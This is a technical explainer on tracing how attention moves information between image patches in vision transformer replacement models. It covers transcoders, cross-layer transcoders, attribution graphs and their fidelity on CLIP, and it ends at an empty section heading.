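# Tracing how attention moves information between image patches in vision transformer replacement models

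## Image patches, attention and replacement models

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard design, which applies the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, to patches instead of words. The network represents each patch as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and alternates between two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between the vectors, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which are small feed-forward networks, transform each vector separately.

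Circuit tracing is a method for finding which internal quantities of a transformer caused which others on a particular input. Researchers developed it on language models. They build a replacement model, a version of the network in which sparse, more readable components stand in for the MLP layers, and draw the causal links between those components as a graph. For an image, the graph must also follow information from one patch to another, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

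### One image through the network

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size, marked by the B, and cuts images into patches 16 pixels on a side. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of the model's internal width, which for the Base size also happens to be 768. This vector is called the patch token, and it keeps that name as later layers update it.

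Attention alone doesn't take into account where a patch is in the image, so the model adds a position embedding to each patch token. Each position in the grid has its own learned vector, which is the same for every image. At the start of training, these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches had similar position embeddings, and so did patches in the same row or column.

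The model also puts an extra token in front of the patches, the [CLS] token (short for "classification"). Its starting vector is a learned constant and it corresponds to no region of the image. An image of H by W pixels with patches of side P gives HW/P² patches, so the count climbs quickly as patches shrink:

| Model | Grid at 224 × 224 | Patch tokens | Tokens with [CLS] | Attention weights per head |
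|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 50 | 2,500 |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 197 | 38,809 |
| Models with 14-pixel patches | 16 × 16 | 256 | 257 | 66,049 |

The number of tokens depends on image resolution as much as on patch size. ViT-B/16 has 577 tokens at 384 by 384 pixels, the resolution Dosovitskiy and colleagues used for most of their fine-tuning.

The tokens then pass through twelve layers, each made of an attention step and an MLP step. With Z for the whole stack of token vectors and LN for layer normalization, one layer computes

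$$Z' = Z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(Z)), \qquad Z_{\text{next}} = Z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(Z'))$$

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of each token's vector, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Each layer adds to a token's vector rather than overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call each token's running sum its residual stream. They were writing about language models, but the same algebra applies to vision transformers. At any depth, the vector at a patch is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers added there, so we can ask how much of it came from the embedding and how much from each layer.

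The MLP consists of two linear maps with a nonlinearity between them, and in the Base size it has 3,072 hidden units. It applies the same weights at all 197 positions, and its output at a patch depends only on the vector at that patch.

At the end, the classifier takes only the final [CLS] vector as input. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, works in a similar way: as Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, one takes the image embedding from the final [CLS] token, compares it with the embeddings of a set of class-name prompts, and picks the closest. A patch therefore has no line of its own to the output. What the network computes at a patch affects the classification only if some attention head later carries it to [CLS], perhaps by way of other patches. Whatever the very last MLP adds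 at the patch positions cannot affect the answer at all. (Some vision transformers have no [CLS] token, and for those this does not hold.)

### What one attention head computes

Each attention layer of a Base model contains 12 heads that run in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. Let x_i be the normalized vector of the token that receives information and x_j that of a token it may receive from. One head computes

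$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The first formula scores every pair of tokens. W_Q turns the receiving token into a "query", W_K turns the source token into a "key", and the score is their dot product divided by the square root of the head's width d (64 here). The softmax then converts each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The resulting table A, with one row per receiving token, is the attention pattern. In the second formula, the head passes each source vector through W_V and W_O and adds up the results, weighted by A.

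Elhage and colleagues pointed out that attention consists of two separable computations, and circuit tracing depends on that observation. The query-key (QK) computation determines where a token attends, and the output-value (OV) computation determines what it copies from there. If a patch on a dog's muzzle attends to a patch on the dog's ear with a weight of 0.3, the muzzle patch receives 0.3 times W_O W_V x_ear. A patch of grass that attended to the ear with the same weight would receive exactly the same vector.

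The OV half is also easier to analyse than the QK half. With the weights in A held constant, the head's output is linear in the source vectors, so doubling the ear vector doubles its contribution. The QK half is not linear in this way. Each score depends on the product of two tokens, and the softmax normalises the scores across all sources, so a higher score for the ear lowers the weight on every other patch.

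ViT-B/16 has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head produces a 197-by-197 table of attention weights. That makes about 5.6 million weights for a single image, compared with 360,000 for ViT-B/32.

A language model that writes from left to right has a causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later ones and so blanks out about half of each attention table. The attention formula in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) therefore covers only the current token and the preceding ones. Image encoders normally have no such mask, so any patch can affect any other at every layer, and [CLS] can both collect information from the patches and send information back to them.

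The practical loss is greater than the doubling in table size. In a text model, position alone rules out many explanations, because nothing at the tenth word can affect the ninth. Patches have no such rule. After one attention layer, every patch token may contain information from every part of the image, and a patch token in layer 8 need not mainly represent its own square. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which heads gather information. They found that some heads covered most of the image even in the lowest layers while others gathered information from nearby patches, and that the distance grew with depth.

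### Transcoders

Attention splits neatly into two parts; the MLP does not. Its hidden units, or neurons, tend to respond to many unrelated things, and a concept that a person would recognise usually lies spread across a large number of them. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to produce the same output as the MLP from the same input while using only a few of its units at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues credit the idea to two earlier groups, who had proposed it without exploring it, and they were the ones to work out how to trace circuits with it. For an MLP input x:

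$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either off or positively active. Other versions use a learned threshold per feature, or keep only the k largest values. Every feature has an encoder vector (its row of W_enc), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector (its column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimizes the squared difference between MLP(x) and TC(x) plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps most features at zero.

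The better-known sparse autoencoder has the same architecture as a transcoder but learns to reconstruct its own input. It can show which features are present before and after an MLP, but the MLP's nonlinear neurons still lie between them. A transcoder replaces the MLP. If an earlier and a later transcoder feature are active at the same token, the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one through the residual stream is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector, ignoring normalization. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input.

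Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on a language model, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features. The sample is small, and the result may not carry over to vision transformers.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, changed the design so that one feature can serve several layers. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature at layer ℓ′ reads the residual stream there and has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for each later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is then

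$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where a^ℓ′ stands for the feature activations at layer ℓ′. If the original network amplifies the same concept over five successive layers, a set of ordinary transcoders may represent it with five linked features, and a CLT can do it with one. The graphs become simpler. The price is in parameters: a twelve-layer model needs 78 decoder matrices instead of 12.

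Chatzoudis and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, and to their knowledge were the first to apply CLTs to vision. In their equations, the encoder takes in the vector of one token at one layer, and the decoders contribute to the MLP outputs of that same token. A CLT therefore carries information across layers but not between image patches.

### Replacement model, local replacement model, attribution graph

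Put transcoders in place of all the MLP layers, leave the attention layers running as usual, and the result is a replacement model. One can give it any image. It computes its own attention patterns from its own residual streams, which will differ somewhat from the original ones, because each transcoder makes errors and later layers receive those errors as input. How well the replacement holds up is an empirical matter. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer language model led to the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of their test prompts. (They had restricted the test to prompts that the original model got right, but with less than 80% confidence.)

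Half is not much if the aim is to explain the original network. For a given input they therefore build something tighter, the local replacement model. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, spell out the construction for image patches as three substitutions:

- Layer normalization keeps the denominator that it had on this input, so what remains of it is linear.
- Each attention layer keeps its value and output matrices but uses the attention pattern recorded on this input.
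- Each MLP becomes its transcoder plus the recorded reconstruction error, the difference between what the MLP produced at each token and what the transcoder produced.

DifFRACT studies FLUX.1, which is an image generator rather than an image encoder. FLUX.1's 1,024 image positions represent patches of the image being generated, and they share attention with 512 text positions. The patch-token problem and the method are still the same. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies this method to Qwen-3 language models, using ordinary per-layer transcoders.

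Replacement models and local replacement models support different claims. A replacement model works on any input but only approximates the original model, while a local replacement model is built for one input, on which it reproduces every activation and the output exactly. This exact match isn't evidence that the transcoders are accurate, because error terms make up for whatever they miss. Transcoders that output only zeros would also give an exact local replacement model, with the entire MLP output in the error terms. Agreement on one input also doesn't show that the two networks work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but may be inaccurate elsewhere.

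When attention patterns and denominators are held constant and transcoders replace the MLPs, each feature's value before thresholding is a sum of linear contributions from earlier parts of the network, plus a constant from the biases. Each edge in the attribution graph records one node's linear contribution to another. The nodes are the active features, each at a particular layer and token, along with the input embeddings, the errors and a target. The target may be an output score, as in the language-model work, or a single feature at a single patch, as in DifFRACT.

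An error node represents the part of an MLP output, at one layer and one token, that the transcoder failed to reproduce. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to it stops there, which can make a graph uninformative. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a language model refused a request written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not determine where the features behind the refusal came from.

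### What the transcoders leave to attention

Every transcoder described so far works on one token at a time. This suits the MLP, which also works per token, but it means that transcoders don't learn how content moves from one patch to another. Only the attention heads move content between patches, and a replacement model keeps those heads as they are. Chatzoudis and colleagues note that their vision transcoders model only the MLP pathway, and they leave attention heads to future work.

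In the dog example, the muzzle is at patch 90 of a 14 by 14 grid numbered row by row, and the ear is at patch 61, two rows up and one column to the left. A feature for "dog's face" is active at patch 90, partly because of the ear. The transcoder at patch 90 never receives the vector at patch 61. Instead, a head in that layer or an earlier one has already added a transformed copy of the ear vector to the residual stream at the muzzle before the transcoder's encoder acts. An attribution graph can give the size of that contribution because the OV computation is linear once the attention pattern is held constant. But it doesn't explain why the head gave the ear an attention weight of 0.3. The QK computation produced that weight from the muzzle and ear vectors and from competition with 195 other tokens, and the local replacement model uses it as a recorded number.

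## Choosing and checking a replacement for the patch tokens

An attribution graph describes each patch token in terms of transcoder features, so a poor transcoder makes the graph unreliable from the start. Researchers first have to decide whether a feature serves one layer or many, which rule keeps most features at zero, how large the patches are, and at which tokens the transcoders replace the MLPs. Then they have to check how closely the altered network still behaves like the original.

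### The choices

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) simplify the graph but need many more parameters. The simplification is especially useful for image models, because their features are repeated across patches as well as across layers.

But the extra parameters in CLTs don't improve accuracy. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced every MLP in CLIP's ViT-B/32 at every token, per-layer transcoders did slightly better than CLTs on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original model scored 61.65%, compared with 53.89% with per-layer transcoders and 51.12% with CLTs.

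The comparison covered three sparsity rules. ReLU-Top-k keeps the k largest positive features at each token. Abs-Top-k keeps the k features with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. A negative feature subtracts its decoder vector, so readers of the graph must interpret both signs. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

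With k = 128 and 12,288 features per layer, these transcoders are sparse by the standards of vision work. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes an image-model toolkit that includes per-layer transcoders for CLIP with 49,152 features and a k between 256 and 1,024. A k of 1,024 is large for a transcoder whose input vector has only 768 entries and which approximates an MLP with 3,072 hidden units. A larger k also makes the graph larger. ViT-B/32 has 50 tokens and 12 layers, so one image can have up to 76,800 active features at k = 128 and 614,400 at k = 1,024.

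Image models may need more active features than language models. Joseph and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders on CLIP's ViT-B/32 used more than 500 features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token for the language model GPT-2 Small. One explanation they suggest is that CLIP has about 50 tokens to hold a whole image while GPT-2 has 1,024 for a text, but they leave the question open. They also found that [CLS] uses a growing share of the available features in deeper layers while the patches use a shrinking share, and they conclude that the best k probably depends on the token type and the layer. The CLIP transcoders in their toolkit vary k by layer, from 256 at layer 1 to 1,024 at most of the others, but use the same k for [CLS] and the patches.

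The last choice is where to apply the replacement. Using the transcoder only at [CLS] and keeping the original MLP at the patches leaves the patches with no features to trace across the image. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. It studies Gemma-3-4B, a language model that accepts images, but trains transcoders only for the language part. Before the first transcoder, a separate image encoder splits the picture into 4,096 patches, passes information between them through its own attention layers and pools them into 256 tokens. The resulting graphs can show what the language model does with those tokens but not how the encoder's patches exchanged information.

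### How closely transcoders copy the MLPs

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained 18 CLTs, one for each combination of two CLIP models (ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16), three datasets and three sparsity rules. The datasets were CIFAR-100, COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and ImageNet-100 (a 100-class part of the ImageNet photo collection). They measured R², the share of the variance in the MLP outputs that the CLT reproduces, averaged over layers and tokens. R² was between 0.89 and 0.95 for 17 of the CLTs and 0.85 for the other, which used Abs-Top-k for ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-100. Since 49 of the 50 tokens in ViT-B/32 are patches, the average mostly reflects how well the CLT reproduces the MLP outputs for patches.

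These figures are respectable; *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.7 to 0.8 for CLTs on two language models, although at different levels of sparsity. But R² dipped in the middle of the network, which the average doesn't show. For ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100 with ReLU-Top-k, R² was at least 0.96 in the first and last layers and fell to about 0.86 around layers 7 to 9 (counting from 0). With the other two rules, it fell to between 0.80 and 0.84 there.

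ViT-B/16 had a higher R² than ViT-B/32 in all nine comparisons, though once by only 0.001. In the paper, Chatzoudis and colleagues hypothesize that this is because smaller patches spread the image over more tokens, so each token has less to represent. Their project page presents this as a finding. The difference in R² could also come from the amount of training data. They trained every CLT for ten passes over its dataset, and ViT-B/16 produces nearly four times as many tokens per image, so its CLTs had nearly four times as many examples to learn from.

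A high R² also doesn't guarantee that the network will work with the transcoder in place. For layers 0 to 10 of CLIP, Joseph and colleagues measured both explained variance and how much of the increase in classification loss from deleting an MLP the transcoder reverses. The layer-4 transcoder explained only 76% of the variance, the lowest figure, yet it reversed 97% of the increase. The layer-2 transcoder explained 93% but reversed only 84%, the worst result. How much a transcoder reverses depends on whether later layers use the part of the output that it misses.

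There is also reason for caution about the loss figures. CLIP's loss in this test was 6.76, only slightly below the 6.91 expected from guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A working classifier should have a much lower loss, so the calculation probably leaves out the factor by which CLIP normally multiplies its similarity scores. Deleting a whole MLP raised the loss by at most 0.12, and the recovery percentages are fractions of these small increases.

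### Replacing the MLPs in a running network

A harder test is to replace several MLPs at once, so that each layer receives the output of the altered layers before it. Chatzoudis and colleagues call this cascaded replacement. Their CLTs were trained only on inputs from the intact network, but in the cascade they receive inputs distorted by their own earlier errors.

With all twelve MLPs replaced, the accuracies (in percent) were:

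| Dataset and model | Original | [CLS] only, range over the three rules | All tokens, JumpReLU | All tokens, ReLU-Top-k | All tokens, Abs-Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, B/32 | 61.65 | 61.33–61.74 | 49.40 | 51.12 | 48.41 |
| CIFAR-100, B/16 | 65.97 | 65.38–66.04 | 62.45 | 58.82 | 56.72 |
| COCO, B/32 | 43.12 | 43.00–43.36 | 38.60 | 39.12 | 40.06 |
| COCO, B/16 | 43.56 | 42.76–43.62 | 43.00 | 42.08 | 34.16 |
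| ImageNet-100, B/32 | 80.42 | 80.26–80.92 | 71.60 | 68.90 | 60.26 |
| ImageNet-100, B/16 | 84.34 | 83.28–84.54 | 83.12 | 80.94 | 70.78 |

Replacing the MLPs at [CLS] alone barely lowers accuracy. Replacing them at all tokens lowers it by between half a point and twenty points, and nearly all of that drop comes from the patches. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32 and ReLU-Top-k, replacing them only at the patches gave 51.12%, the same as replacing them at all tokens. JumpReLU on ViT-B/16 lost the least accuracy. The all-token columns are the better starting point for tracing between patches, because the original MLPs still processed the patches in the [CLS] test.

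Accuracy overstates how closely even the [CLS] replacement matches the original. In a further test on ViT-B/32 and CIFAR-100, Chatzoudis and colleagues counted how often the predicted class changed. Replacing every layer at [CLS] raised accuracy by only 0.07 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, but it changed the prediction for 10.4% of images. Replacing every layer at the patches changed 35.2% of predictions.

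Higher accuracy than the original is also an error for tracing, because it means the replacement is doing something the original network doesn't do. For example, using Abs-Top-k at the patches from layer 8 onwards raised ViT-B/32's CIFAR-100 accuracy from 61.65% to 63.53%. That gain may still be useful for classification.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a more faithful replacement at full depth, used to build circuits for how image models recognise abstract ideas in icons. The per-layer transcoders had 49,152 features and k = 1,024, and were trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on the icons. With all twelve of CLIP's MLPs replaced, the network gave the same label as the original for 90.2% of images, and its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 72.9%. The transcoders explained 92.2% of the variance on average,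 hardly more than the best CLTs for ViT-B/32. The larger k and larger dictionary may account for the better result, but the two studies also used different images and labels, so comparing them can't show whether this is the reason.

Ding and colleagues did the same for a version of DINOv2 with 14-pixel patches. DINOv2 is an image model trained without text or labels. The transcoders explained 98.0% of the variance, and the final image embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.968 with the originals (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.923 for CLIP.

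### Why an error at one patch spreads

The attention layers in a replacement model still run, so they move a transcoder's error between patches along with everything else. Suppose the transcoder's output at patch j, on the dog's ear, differs from the MLP's by a vector e_j. Leaving normalization aside, every token i that attends to the ear in the next layer receives an extra A_ij W_O W_V e_j. A single attention layer can therefore spread part of the error to every patch and to [CLS].

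The error also changes where tokens attend. With errors e_i at the receiving token and e_j at the source, the score between them shifts by

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q e_i)^\top W_K x_j + (W_Q x_i)^\top W_K e_j + (W_Q e_i)^\top W_K e_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The first term comes from a distorted query and affects token i's attention to every token. The second comes from a distorted key and affects every token's attention to token j. Small shifts in the scores matter because the softmax exponentiates them. If the muzzle token gave the ear token a weight of 0.30 and the ear's score rises by 0.7, the weight becomes 0.46, and the share left for all other tokens drops from 0.70 to 0.54. This changes how much information the muzzle token receives from each patch, including patches where the transcoder made no mistake.

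When a head sums over many patches, errors that point in random directions would partly average out, but similar errors would not. For example, if the transcoder lacks a feature for fur, it will be wrong in a similar way at every furry patch.

The layer-by-layer results fit this account. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only the patch MLPs of ViT-B/32 with ReLU-Top-k, and began the replacement at earlier and earlier layers, accuracy on CIFAR-100 went as follows:

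| First layer replaced (all later ones too) | 11 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 61.65 | 61.73 | 61.69 | 61.16 | 59.52 | 57.02 | 54.20 | 51.12 |

The first value equals the original exactly because nothing uses the patches after the last MLP. More surprisingly, replacing layers 7 to 9 doesn't reduce accuracy, even though the CLT reconstructs them worst, and the steep losses begin only at layer 5. An error made at layer 9 passes through two more attention layers, compared with eight for an error made at layer 3. Safe replacement of the late layers is therefore weaker evidence that their transcoders are good than it might seem. Early layers may also do work that is harder to do without, so depth may not be the only reason. Running the same cascade with the original attention patterns held fixed would separate errors that attention copies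 between patches from errors caused by shifts in attention, but Chatzoudis and colleagues didn't do that.

### A score for depth

Chatzoudis and colleagues use the sum from which a CLT builds each MLP output to measure how much each layer supplies. Let c be the contribution of source layer i to target layer j at token t, and ŷ the full reconstruction there. The score is

$$C_{i \to j} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\langle c^{(t)}_{i \to j},\ \hat{y}^{(t)}_j\rangle}{\lVert \hat{y}^{(t)}_j \rVert^2}\right]$$

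where T is the number of tokens and the expectation averages over images. The inner product gives the part of a contribution that points the same way as the total, so the scores for one target layer add up to 1. Source layers with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and −0.1 would mean that the last one partly works against the other two.

For patch tokens, most of the score at each layer goes to that layer itself, with a little going to neighbouring layers and some consistently going to layer 0. For [CLS], the score is spread across many layers, and several early layers match or exceed the final layer's share. Chatzoudis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that [CLS] gathers information over the whole depth of the network.

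Part of the pattern may come from the lack of constant terms in their equations for the CLT. [CLS] starts as the same vector for every image. The standard sparse autoencoders that Joseph and colleagues trained on [CLS] used under 5% of their features in the first four layers, which suggests that it varies little at first. Early [CLS] features could therefore be standing in for the missing constant, in which case they would score highly without carrying much information about the image.

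To test the score, Chatzoudis and colleagues ranked the source layers for each image and removed contributions from the reconstruction of the final MLP output in ViT-B/32. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move from the original ones.

| Dataset (all tokens) | All contributions | Without the top layer | Top four layers only |
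|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.31% (0.0104) | 59.68% (0.0800) | 59.96% (0.0714) |
| COCO | 43.26% (0.0103) | 42.98% (0.1619) | 43.02% (0.0156) |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.54% (0.0073) | 74.94% (0.2320) | 80.56% (0.0109) |

According to the project page, removing the highest-scoring layer causes "substantial degradation". This is true on ImageNet-100, but on COCO accuracy barely changes. The KL divergence on COCO still grows sixteenfold, so the removal clearly changes the output without changing many of the top predicted classes. The companion claim that four layers are enough fails on CIFAR-100, where keeping only four does nearly as much harm as removing the highest-scoring one. The experiments also lacked a control that removed a random or low-scoring layer.

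The "all tokens" label is broader than what this experiment tests, because the experiment alters only the last MLP, whose output at the patches never reaches [CLS]. Including the patches can change which layer ranks first, but any effect on the prediction comes through [CLS], so the patch scores remain untested.

Even a fully validated score would show only which layers contribute to a patch, not which other patches do, because a CLT carries nothing between patches. When a head copies information about the ear into the muzzle's residual stream and a muzzle feature then responds, the contribution is assigned to the muzzle feature's layer, and the score doesn't include the ear. The project page's summary of the result, "patches remain local", is true only of layers, since a patch could take most of its content from the far side of the image and still produce the same scores.

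## Tracing a feature from one patch to another with attention frozen

With the attention patterns fixed, the path from a feature on the dog's ear to a feature on its muzzle is a chain of matrix multiplications. A single backward pass measures every such path into the muzzle feature.

### The procedure

Tracing starts from a target, which is one feature at one layer and one patch. It explains the target's preactivation, which is its value before ReLU sets negative values to zero. If a feature is active at forty patches, each patch has its own attention weights and therefore its own explanation, so the researcher has to choose one patch. When Mazur and colleagues compared graphs from different stages of image generation, they chose the position with the largest preactivation.

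The steps are:

1. Run the original network once on the image. Store the token vectors that enter the first layer. For every layer, also store each head's attention pattern, the normalization denominators, the MLP outputs, the transcoder's feature activations and its reconstruction errors.
2. Hold these quantities fixed. The attention layers keep their value and output matrices but no longer compute queries, keys or a softmax. Layer normalization still subtracts the mean, which is a linear operation, but divides by the stored denominator.
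3. Send one backward pass from the target's preactivation to the first layer, treating every MLP output as a constant. This gives a gradient vector for each token at each layer. The gradient tells us how much the preactivation would change if we added a given vector to that token's residual stream at that depth.
4. For every active feature below the target, take the dot product of its decoder vector and the gradient at the point where the decoder vector enters the residual stream. Multiply by the feature's activation. The result is the feature's contribution to the target. For error and input nodes, take the dot product of the stored vector and the gradient.

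The backward pass follows the residual stream around the MLPs, so it doesn't require the transcoders. At this stage, Mazur and colleagues return the stored MLP outputs and keep the transcoder weights off the GPU. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for language models that similarly loads decoder vectors from disk only when needed.

Another method is to switch off each source feature in turn and measure how the target changes. This takes one run of the network per active feature, or up to 76,800 runs to explain one target in ViT-B/32. Hanna and colleagues note that this takes a lot of compute even for small models, and that gradient approximations on an unfrozen network are faster but less accurate. In the frozen network, the gradient is exact because the target depends linearly on the source features.

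### The weight of an edge

Suppose the source feature is in one layer and the target is in the next, so that one attention layer lies between them. The source has decoder vector d and activation z_j at patch j. The target has encoder vector f and is at patch i. Write N_j for the frozen normalization before attention at patch j, and N′_i for the one before the target's MLP. Both are now fixed matrices, with their constant shifts set aside. The contribution is

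$$E_{j \to i} = z_j \left( [i=j]\; f^\top N'_i\, d \;+\; \sum_{h} A^{h}_{ij}\; f^\top N'_i\, W_O^h W_V^h N_j\, d \right)$$

where h runs over the heads and [i = j] is 1 if source and target are at the same patch and 0 otherwise. The first term is the residual path: the source adds d to its own patch's running sum, and the target's encoder responds to it there. The second term is the attention path. Each head transforms d with its output-value (OV) matrices, scales it by the attention weight and adds it to patch i.

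Ameisen and colleagues call everything in the large brackets the virtual weight, because it plays the part that an ordinary weight between two neurons would play if the frozen network were one big fully connected network. An edge is then the source's activation times its virtual weight. When more layers lie in between, the formula keeps this shape, and the gradient from step 3 supplies the bracket:

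$$E_{j \to i} = z_j\; d^\top g_j$$

Here g_j is the gradient of the target's preactivation with respect to patch j's residual stream just after the source's MLP. A cross-layer transcoder feature has a separate decoder vector and gradient for each layer it writes to below the target. To get the edge, we multiply each decoder vector by its gradient, sum these products over those layers, and multiply the sum by the feature's activation.

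The virtual weight depends on both the trained network and the image. The factor f·W_O W_V d depends only on the network's weights, like the dot product between two features at the same token (ignoring normalization), so one could calculate in advance which heads can carry an ear feature to a face feature. But the attention weight that multiplies this factor is computed from a particular image, so a large edge in one graph doesn't imply a large edge between the same two features in another image's graph.

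The OV matrices are also the same for every pair of patches. If a head passes on more from neighbouring patches than from distant ones, that difference appears in the stored attention weights, which the graph treats as fixed.

### Three patches and one head

Suppose an image has only three patches: the muzzle (patch 1), the ear (patch 2) and some grass (patch 3). The target is a "dog's face" feature at patch 1. In the muzzle's row of the attention pattern, the single head gives patches 1, 2 and 3 weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The source is a "fur" feature one layer down, with an activation of 2.0 on the muzzle, 3.0 on the ear and 0 on the grass. The fur feature's weight onto the target is 0.5 through the head, before scaling by attention, and 0.1 along patch 1's own residual path.

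| Source patch | Attention weight | Activation | Through the head | Along the residual path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (muzzle) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 (ear) | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.05 | none | 1.05 |
| 3 (grass) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The fur feature contributes 1.45 in total, and 1.05 of that comes from the ear. The backward pass would produce virtual weights of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.05 for the three patches. The grass has a positive weight but contributes nothing because the fur feature is inactive there. If it had been active, each unit of activation would have added 0.05.

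An attention map alone would show 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which is a poor guide to the contributions. The grass has a nonzero attention weight although this feature contributes nothing from there. The map also doesn't show whether a contribution is positive or negative. If the weight through the head were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the muzzle would attend to the ear just as much, but the ear would lower the "dog's face" feature by 1.05.

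### Why the contributions add up

The vector that the target's encoder receives is a sum. It contains the patch's original embedding, what every earlier MLP added at that patch, and what attention brought from elsewhere, which itself consists of embeddings and MLP outputs from other patches. Each MLP output is in turn a sum of active decoder vectors, a bias and an error. With patterns and denominators fixed, everything between these pieces and the target is linear apart from some constants. A linear map of a sum is the sum of the maps, so the preactivation h* splits exactly:

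$$h^* - b_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{\text{features}} E \;+\; \sum_{\text{errors}} E \;+\; \sum_{\text{inputs}} E$$

Mazur and colleagues call this the conservation invariant. The constant b_eff collects the terms that don't come from any source node: the target's encoder bias, the decoder biases, the biases in the attention layers, and the fixed shifts that normalization adds. They keep the decoder biases out of the error nodes so that an error node measures only what the transcoder doesn't reproduce.

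Suppose that other features contribute −0.20, error nodes 0.15 and the input embeddings 0.30. Adding the fur feature's 1.45 brings the total to 1.70, and a constant of −0.50 makes the preactivation 1.20. If a researcher adds up the edges and gets 1.10 instead of 1.70, contributions totaling 0.60 are missing.

In a vision transformer, the input contribution can be split further. The vector entering the first layer at a patch is the sum of the patch's projected colour values and its position embedding, so by linearity each has its own contribution. The position embedding is the same for every image, so a target that receives a large contribution from it depends partly on where the patch is, regardless of what the patch shows. The [CLS] token's input node is a learned constant and contains no information about the image, but it is still worth keeping because it shows how much of a preactivation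 would be present for any image.

The sum explains a feature's preactivation, not whether the feature is active. With ReLU the difference is small, because ReLU leaves a positive preactivation unchanged. Mazur and colleagues point out that the decomposition also works for an inactive feature, where it can show which sources suppressed it. Several of the vision studies used Top-k transcoders, in which a feature's preactivation must also be among the k largest at its patch. The feature's incoming edges can't show how large the other preactivations were.

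The sums fall a little short because Mazur and colleagues discard contributions smaller than 0.001. For 51 targets at image positions, the remaining contributions missed h* − b_eff by a median of 6.5%, and by 28.8% in the worst case. For 35 targets at text positions, the median was 4.2%. Part of the reason is probably that similar patches can each contribute too little to be kept. A hundred patches of sky that contribute 0.0009 each would add up to 0.09, but the cut-off removes them all. Rounding was not the main reason, since tracing four targets again at higher numerical precision changed the shortfall by at most 0.35 percentage points.

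Percentages of this kind are hard to compare between models. On FLUX.1[dev], a slower relative of the main generator studied, the median shortfall was 20.3%. In absolute terms, this was smaller than the shortfall for the image targets above (2.55 compared with 3.10), but the quantity to explain was only about a quarter as large.

Conservation holds exactly for any transcoder, good or bad, as does the local replacement model's match with the original model. A conservation check can reveal a programming mistake or a missing node, but not a wrong label on a feature.

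### Heads and routes inside one edge

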